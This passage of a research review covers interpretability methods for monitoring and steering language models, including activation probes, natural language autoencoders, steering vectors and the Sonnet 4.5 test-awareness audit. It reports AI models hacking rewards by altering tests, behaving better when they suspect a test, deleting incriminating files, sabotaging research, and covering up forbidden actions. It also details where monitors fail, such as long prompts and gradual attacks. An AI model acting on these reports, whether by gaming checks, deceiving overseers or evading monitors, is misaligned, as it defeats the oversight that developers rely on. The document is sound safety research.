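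Developers have to choose the labels before training, so they can't later remove a topic that no label covers. The blogger guydar, in *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, proposes choosing which weights each text uses by its similarity to other texts, so that developers could pick out a topic after training, but this is a sketch without experiments. Guydar also warns that because gradient routing lets every text use all the weights, knowledge of one topic may leak into the weights for another when the two often occur together. Anthropic cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them cleanly.

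## Locating concepts in order to monitor a model

If developers can't separate a dangerous capability from the rest of what a model knows, they can leave it in place and watch for people using it. An activation monitor does this by reading a concept from the model's activations as it runs. The monitor needs a representational location, such as neuron 2 in the two-neuron network, but not a causal one.

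The safety argument for these monitors has four premises. First, a model represents what its developer wants to catch, such as a user's harmful intent, the model's own deception, or its belief that it is being tested. Second, a classifier can read this representation. Third, the classifier can still read it in situations unlike those it was trained on. Fourth, the classifier catches things that an overseer reading the model's outputs and written reasoning would miss.

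How well these premises hold depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. If a user asks for help breaking into a server, the request is in the prompt, so people can label examples and measure how often a monitor is right. But another language model can read the same prompt, so monitoring activations may add little. If the model is deceiving someone, the text may show no sign of it, in which case nobody has reliable labels for measuring the monitor's accuracy.

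### How an activation monitor works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected prompts with labels, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on them, and recorded the activations at every token in one layer near the middle of the model. A probe has to turn all these recordings into a single score for the prompt. The simplest kind scores each token with the same weights w and takes the average:

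score = (1/n)·Σ w·x_j

where x_j is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Once the model is in use, the probe scores each new prompt, and the developer can step in when a score passes a chosen threshold.

A linear probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway in order to answer. If each activation has 5,120 numbers, the probe adds about 5,120 multiplications per token, while a second language model with 10 billion active parameters would need roughly 10 billion. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they compared them with.

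### Harmful requests in very long prompts

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly when the harmful part of a prompt is short and the rest is long. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 8 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 3.5, well above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.55, and the probe misses the attack.

Kramár and colleagues tested this with prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made these by placing a request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. Their averaging probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better, because a million small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.

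One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of an average. This caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 8 per cent of harmless long prompts, because among so many tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. The researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages as the score. In the example above, the 50 harmful tokens produce a score of 8 however long the prompt is. A single token that scores 8 among nine that score −1 produces an average of only −0.1 if the weights are equal.

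The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
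| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Highest-scoring token | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Highest run of ten (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best had an overall error of 2.53.

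The paper says at one point that one of its probes outperforms every language model, but in its own results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21) both have lower overall errors than any probe. The margins of error are wide, though, so it seems fair to say that the probes perform comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost. The probes were clearly worse on gradual attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns.

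False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 out of every million prompts are attacks. At the error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them, but it would also flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts (0.7 per cent). A developer can't block 7,000 ordinary prompts to stop 91 attacks, so Kramár and colleagues use the probe alone for clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Combining the probe with Flash in this way gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

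All these improvements came from changing how the probe combines tokens. The researchers used the same default layer throughout and didn't search the network for the best place to read harmful intent. That layer was good enough for a monitor that went into production.

### Catching harm while an agent works

A monitor for an agent has to check what the model does as well as what the user asks for. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. Their Iris Cyber Probe gives a new score after every token, so it can raise an alarm before a harmful command runs. It takes the 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's layers, compresses them to 64, and feeds these to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation. The whole probe has about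 350,000 parameters.

The training data consisted of 52,387 long conversations. A language model divided each into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labelled them under a policy on cyber misuse, producing over a million labels. Probes trained on chunks were much better at locating harmful assistance than probes trained on whole conversations, scoring 0.863 against 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Probes trained on whole conversations were slightly better at telling which conversations contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947).

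Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with several language models that read the text, including Kimi K3, a large open model. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a validation set, then kept those thresholds fixed. The results are percentages.

| Test | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 |
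| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Harmful single requests caught (outside data) | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| Harmless single requests flagged (outside data) | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged (outside data) | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Iris led by 20 points on harmful chunks partly because it flagged more chunks of every kind. It still led when the researchers compared the monitors at equal false-alarm rates, scoring 0.884 against 0.781 on the same scale as before. Most of its false alarms came in conversations that contained harm. It flagged 21 per cent of the harmless chunks in those conversations, and 0.8 per cent of the chunks in conversations that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

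For someone who only wants to know which conversations are harmful, though, the two monitors were nearly equal. The comparison also favours Iris in a way that has nothing to do with activations. Iris learned from a million labels produced by the same procedure that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 got only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Fine-tuning a text monitor on the same labels would show how much of the lead comes from reading activations. On data from outside sources, where Iris's practice with those labels should help less, Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms. (The coding sessions are not a strict comparison, because Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole while Iris had a chance to go wrong at every token.)

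Iris did well on one outside test of a different kind. An external company's automated attacker had got harmful help from Beam in 8.27 per cent of its attempts. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, and Iris flagged all but 0.56 per cent of attempts by the end of the model's response. The attacker had received no feedback from Iris, so the test measures how well the probe recognises new attacks, not how well it resists someone trying to evade it.

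Iris slowed Beam slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, Iris reduced Beam's output by 4.8 per cent when it shared a processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running Iris on its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6 per cent.

Again, the exact layer does not seem to have been critical. The researchers tried three layers for each probe design, and the best was layer 26 for Iris and layer 30 for several others.

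### How much activations add to the text

The baseline for probes is a text monitor, which doesn't require locating a concept inside the model. In both cyber studies, at least one text monitor came close to the probes or beat them on some tests. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked, in a more controlled way, whether a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the behaviour happened or can do as well when the model rereads the conversation afterwards.

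In one task, a model judges whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, and the user hints at an answer. In the other, the model decides whether to accept a code change, and the contributor's notes contain a planted instruction to accept it. The data includes only cases where the model gave the suggested answer, and the monitor has to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the suggestion. The researchers knew whether it would have because they had also run each case without the suggestion. They switched off written reasoning so that the monitor couldn't rely on it.

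Their monitor is more powerful than an ordinary probe. It is a set of small added weights that switch on after the model has answered and can draw on everything the model computed before that. The researchers first added either a random vector or its opposite to the residual stream and trained the monitor to tell which, confirming that it could detect something present only in the activations. They then trained and tested separate monitors on four versions of each conversation: the original run, an exact replay under a system prompt explaining that it was a replay, the same text pasted into a single message, and a paraphrase.

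The table gives the range of scores across four models. Each score is the probability that the monitor ranks a random case where the suggestion changed the answer above a random case where it didn't.

| What the monitor had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Exact replay with a system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
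| Only the gap between the scores of the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |

The original run was best for every model, but it beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Its advantage was larger when paraphrasing the input changed whether the suggestion worked, which is when the meaning of the text is least informative.

So someone with the transcript and the model has most of what the monitor needs. When the same model rereads the same words, many of its activations are probably much like the original ones. Someone with only the transcript might not do as well, but Oldfield and colleagues also cite recent studies in which monitors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over monitors that read only text.

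The last row of the table shows that the gap between the model's preferences for the two answers predicts the label well on its own. If the model only slightly preferred the suggested answer, it would probably have given the other one without the suggestion. A monitor that picks up this gap is useful, but its builder has located a measure of how close the choice was rather than a tendency to please the user.

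The case for reading activations gets stronger if models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its research priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and found direct evidence of reasoning and reactions that never appeared in the output.

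### Deception and cheating

Detecting deception is the obvious use for an activation monitor, because successful deception leaves no sign in the model's text. According to Kramár and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed that linear probes can reliably detect an intention to deceive.

Training examples are a problem for deception probes, because they must include cases in which the model is known to be deceiving. Researchers can produce such cases by telling a model to lie, but then the probe may learn to detect the instruction. It may also respond to deception as a topic. The Gemini probes had a similar weakness. The selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous data breach had worked. A deception probe would probably have the same trouble when a model is writing a villain's lines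 or explaining how a fraud works. A low rate of false alarms on everyday chat is weak evidence of how the probe would perform in these cases, and if real deception is rare, false alarms would outnumber real detections even at a low rate.

Reward hacking is easier to study. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests that its code has to pass. Someone can often check this from what the model did, so the labels don't depend on guessing what it intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools.)

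Training a model against a monitor may teach it to evade the monitor while still misbehaving. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used a probe's readings to shape the rewards in training, which kept reward hacking low in all three training runs. Afterwards, the original probe still flagged nearly all of 278 labelled examples of hacking, with few false alarms among 275 honest responses. This shows that the concept was still readable in the same place after training. But the examples came from a fixed set, and the trained models may have developed ways of hacking unlike those in the set.

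Researchers train SAEs to separate concepts that overlap, so SAE features might be a better input for such probes than raw activations. Kramár and colleagues mention SAEs among recent attempts to improve on linear probes, but neither their selected probe nor Iris uses them. SAE features also had no advantage in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, although it tested how well methods locate concepts, not how well they monitor a model.

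### Describing activations in words

A probe finds only the concept it was trained to find, so developers won't have one for a problem they haven't thought of. SAEs avoid this limitation by learning features without labels. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that SAEs can miss concepts unpredictably and that features are sometimes hard to interpret. Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, turns an activation directly into a few paragraphs of English.

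A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor, so the verbaliser has a reason to include it.

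At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never had an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train it to summarise the text that led up to each activation, using summaries written by another Claude model. They also train the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage, the descriptions account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. This raises the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

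The objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle end up using a code that people cannot read. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep the text in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Monitoring a model without choosing a concept first can reveal problems that researchers would be unlikely to train a probe for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, starting well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

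The researchers also tested whether a description was related to the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ends the next line of the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations as a steering vector. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

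Descriptions can also be false. An NLA may name a particular king when the text mentions only the king's dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. Confabulation is a serious weakness in a monitor, because whether a model is planning to deceive somebody may be one of the details the NLA gets wrong.

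Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measurements changed when they should. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can detect this belief when the model doesn't express it. The checks support that conclusion on average, but they can't confirm any single description. The verbaliser is itself a language model and might infer from an artificial-looking scenario that it is a test, whether or not the original model did. For reasons of this kind, the researchers used other methods to corroborate their case studies.

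Researchers using NLAs don't have to choose a concept, but they still have to choose which layer and tokens to examine. Each NLA reads a single layer, somewhere between the middle and the end of the model, and describes one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that steering the rhyme failed so often partly because the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens. The descriptions also leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variation unexplained. Since training rewards accuracy on the activation as a whole, a description can omit a rare concept that changes the activation only slightly, with little effect on the reward.

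NLAs also need much more compute than probes, because a full-sized language model has to write several paragraphs for each activation. Reading every token this way would take far more compute than producing the answer did. It would make sense to use NLAs on selected transcripts to find out what to look for, and then train a probe to look for it everywhere.

### Monitors in use

Companies already use activation monitors, usually together with other checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models inside the company. The layers above are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally people. This resembles the arrangement that worked best for Gemini, in which the monitor that needs the least compute runs first and those that need more run after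 it.

Lindsey, at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that read activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general because many of the techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

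## Locating concepts in order to steer and audit a model

A monitor reads a concept from a model's activations without changing the model. Researchers also use the directions they locate to intervene, whether to change how a model behaves while it runs, influence what it learns in fine-tuning, or find out why it did something. Some of these uses depend more than others on the direction meaning what its label suggests. Someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less needs only a direction that has this effect. An auditor who suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, and then reports how the model behaves without it, needs the direction to represent that awareness and little else.

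### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between two average activations. Suppose a model's residual stream has only three dimensions, and a researcher records it at the last token of two pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt describes a test and the other describes real use.

| | Test | Real use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (4, 5, 1) | (0, 2, 3) | (4, 3, −2) |
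| Second pair | (4, 7, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 5, 2) |
| Average | (4, 6, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 4, 0) |

The steering vector is (3, 4, 0). In the third dimension the pairs differ by −2 and 2, which average to 0. That dimension has no consistent connection with testing in these prompts. A vector made from the first pair alone would have kept the −2, and steering with it would also have changed whatever unrelated property that dimension represents.

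Dividing the vector by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The product x·u measures how far an activation x points in that direction. It averages 7.2 for the test prompts and 2.2 for the real-use prompts. A new activation of (4, 5, 5) scores 6.4, which suggests that the model is treating the situation as a test. Subtracting 5u changes the activation to (1, 1, 5), which scores 1.4. This is below the real-use average, so a strength of 5 is slightly more than the researcher needs. In a real model, too small a push has no visible effect and too large a push makes the text incoherent, so researchers usually try several strengths.

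### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can simply ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with this and other alternatives on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma-2 models and two layers in each. For each concept they had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. Every method then had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score was

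score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a model gets no credit for writing about baseball if it ignores the question. For the steering methods, the researchers used one set of instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept and another set to measure the score.

They also scored most of the methods on how well they could detect a concept in a passage, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the two models and their layers.

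| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, at about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, and its lead was wider on the larger model. The only steering method that came near fine-tuning was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves. It trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model.

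In this benchmark, finding where a concept is easiest to read did little to help control it. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A probe may give weight to a dimension only because it cancels noise in another, and adding those weights to the residual stream can push the model into states it never normally reaches. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

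The choice of layer mattered more for steering than it seemed to for monitors. In the larger model, difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Even at layer 20, it scored far below prompting.

The benchmark favours prompting in one respect, because developers train these models to follow instructions and mentioning a topic is an easy one. A prompt may work less well on a belief about the model's situation or a habit picked up in training. The benchmark's concepts also came from automatically written labels for SAE features. Many of those labels describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor scores.

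Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and measured what share of each post's tokens activated each SAE feature. They matched features to tags, discarded rare tags and features with little predicted effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering the larger Gemma model with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

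This moves SAEs up the ranking, though perhaps not as far as it seems. The LoRA figure comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have done so too. Keeping only the features that match a tag well also limits the test to concepts the SAEs happen to contain, so a good score doesn't mean that an SAE will contain the particular concept someone needs.

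Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's results is more encouraging for the idea that concepts can be located. Steering became only modestly worse when they stopped filtering features by predicted effect. Features chosen only because a topic activated them still tended to push the model towards that topic. They nonetheless describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

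Researchers can also build a steering vector into a model's weights. In 2026, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra found that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself. It wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and used it to edit some of Qwen's MLP output matrices without any training. According to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. Wang and Veitch's edits to attention heads had the same form. Astra's synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own answers, possibly because the two texts in each short pair differ in little except the repetition.

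### Shaping what a model learns

Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, sometimes start behaving badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If they can find the direction along which the model changes, they can try to reverse the change afterwards or prevent it during training.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether steering could reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model towards honesty, using a vector computed from the model before fine-tuning. Two versions of the method lowered the rate to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. On a separate test of honesty, the steered models scored 79.4 and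 74.6 per cent, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Over half of the misalignment remained even though honesty rose above its original level, so the fine-tuning probably changed more than the model's honesty.

The old vector could still work if fine-tuning had partly rotated the honesty direction, so the evidence does not establish the paper's inference that no rotation occurred. If the direction had turned by 45 degrees, the old vector would still have had 71 per cent of its length along the new direction.

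An alternative to steering is more training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared the two on agents that handle images and text. Further fine-tuning on harmless responses reduced misalignment more than steering did, but neither removed it completely.

Prevention is more interesting because it changes the weights that training produces. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors (2025) are steering vectors for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to collect activations with and without the trait. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor for the trait, or subtract the vector while the model runs.

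Researchers can also add the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the training data would push the model 3 units along the vector's direction. If the researcher adds those 3 units, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so training should do little to build the trait into the weights. When the researcher stops adding the vector after training, the model should return to roughly its original position along that direction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) calls this preventive steering.

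Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, does the opposite and removes the unwanted direction while the model trains. For a direction u of length 1, every activation x becomes

x − (x·u)u

Removing the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes the activation (4, 5, 5) to (0.16, −0.12, 5), which scores 0 along u. Later layers receive that 0 however the weights change, so training can't fit the data better by strengthening the concept and has to do so another way. After training, the researcher stops removing the direction. Both methods depend on having located the trait fairly completely. If the model can also express the trait along a direction the researcher hasn't covered, training may use that direction instead.

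*BLOCK-EM* (2026) is a related method that tests the features it locates by intervention before using them in training. The researchers fine-tune a model until it becomes misaligned, then look for SAE features whose activity has changed on 44 test prompts. They steer with these candidates to see which can induce misalignment and which can repair it. Then they repeat the fine-tuning from the original model, adding a penalty when a selected feature moves past its original level in the harmful direction.

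These techniques compete with much simpler methods. Inoculation prompting, for example, works like preventive steering but uses a prompt instead of a vector. The trainer asks for the bad trait in the system prompt during fine-tuning and drops the request afterwards. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* notes that such interventions also make a model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. This would be a drawback if the trainer wanted the model to learn the task, though it isn't one when the data is insecure code.

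Stopping training early is simpler still. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved models repeatedly while training them to write insecure code, and looked for the last version that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. In the runs that led to emergent misalignment, that version had learned 93 per cent of the task on average. The share ranged from 75 to 100 per cent, so in some runs stopping early would leave a substantial part of the task unlearned. Both early stopping and *BLOCK-EM* require prompts that reveal the misalignment, but *BLOCK-EM* also requires an SAE and a second training run.

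### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one set of tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In a typical one, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence without the deletion being logged. The previous model, Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11 per cent of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in none. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80 per cent of them that the situation looked like a test, which made its good result suspicious.

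Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* explains that throwing out the runs with such remarks would not have been enough, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it and behave better as a result. The team therefore used an SAE on a middle layer to compare the final model with a version from earlier in training. On the misalignment tests, the features whose activity had grown most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. Feature activity on ordinary documents had hardly changed.

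The team chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features. They computed each of the other four from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activation at the last token of one prompt from the activation at the last token of the other. They then steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every token, and reran the tests.

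| Test | Runs where Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often, but only some made it misbehave. The usually quoted rate of 8 per cent is the highest of 14 results on one set of tests. With 100 scenarios, a measured rate of 8 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 15 per cent.

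Any strong disturbance might make a model careless, so the team also steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE features. These made the model mention testing somewhat less often but produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs. Chance can't explain the difference between this rate and 8 in 100. The team also used a classifier to exclude garbled answers.

The comparison with random vectors is a good control for the SAE features but a weaker one for the pairs of prompts, because the team did not scale those four vectors to the same length as the random ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the best method in this audit was a vector from a single pair. Its result may therefore come from steering the model more or less strongly than the random vectors did.

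Comparisons with random features also can't rule out that a vector mixes awareness of testing with something else, such as ethical caution. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode ethics. This reasoning is more convincing for the vectors made from prompt pairs than for the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", which also makes the word "fraud" more likely. A model with that feature suppressed might delete evidence because it no longer treats the situation as a test, or because it has become worse at detecting that something is wrong. In one run with a different vector suppressed, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the matter, and the system card says the steering may just have degraded the model's reasoning.

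The team then checked whether the features matter without steering. They ran the earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and excluded the runs where it mentioned a test. In the remaining runs, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment weakly, but better than chance. So awareness of testing probably affects the model's ordinary behaviour, but it accounts for little of the variation between runs.

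In longer conversations, where another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour, suppressing some of the vectors again had larger effects than suppressing random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. It found no evidence of strategic deception, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Google DeepMind gives a more dramatic account, in which the model deliberately chooses the most ethical action to pass the test.

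Without locating a concept, the auditors could have insisted in a prompt that the scenario was real, but that probably would not have helped, since a tester would write the same thing. They could also have written more realistic tests, which Anthropic itself calls for, but Google DeepMind's researchers expect it to become very difficult to make tests realistic enough. Steering also gave an answer about the model Anthropic was about to release, in time for the release. This is the best case so far for locating a concept in order to do something that prompting and fine-tuning do badly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which calls for researchers to show that their methods beat those two baselines, cites Anthropic's audit as an example of interpretability put to practical use.

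The problem persists, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested. Auditors now also have real incidents to explain. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's auditors now use natural language autoencoders as well as steering.

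### Looking for hidden behaviour in single neurons

Steering vectors need contrasting examples and SAEs need a large training run, but neurons are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap, whose study of unlearning appeared in the same post, tested whether neurons could be used instead. Each MLP neuron has one fixed output vector, so it behaves like a steering vector that the model adds in certain contexts.

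The usual objection is that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons write to the stream. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron with several meanings across all texts can therefore have only one in a particular text.

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors made more likely. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. That is a good result for a method with no training, though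 in AxBench most trained steering vectors did much worse than prompting.

Neurons look most useful for auditing. Shone and Dunlap took models that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw and compared every neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The flaws included backdoors (where a secret trigger changes the model's behaviour), emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning (where a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data). They found neurons behind the trained behaviour, and the tools they built on the comparison helped an auditor discover the behaviour from the weights. This can work partly because fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had, so descriptions made for the original model still applied. However, an auditor needs the original model, which developers always have for their own models but outsiders often don't.

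### What successful steering is evidence for

Wang and Veitch showed that an edit can work as well at random attention heads as at the ones a probe selects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions whether a direction that steers a model corresponds to a concept at all. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If directions corresponded to concepts in a simple way, lengthening a vector would strengthen the same concept, and adding two vectors would combine their concepts.

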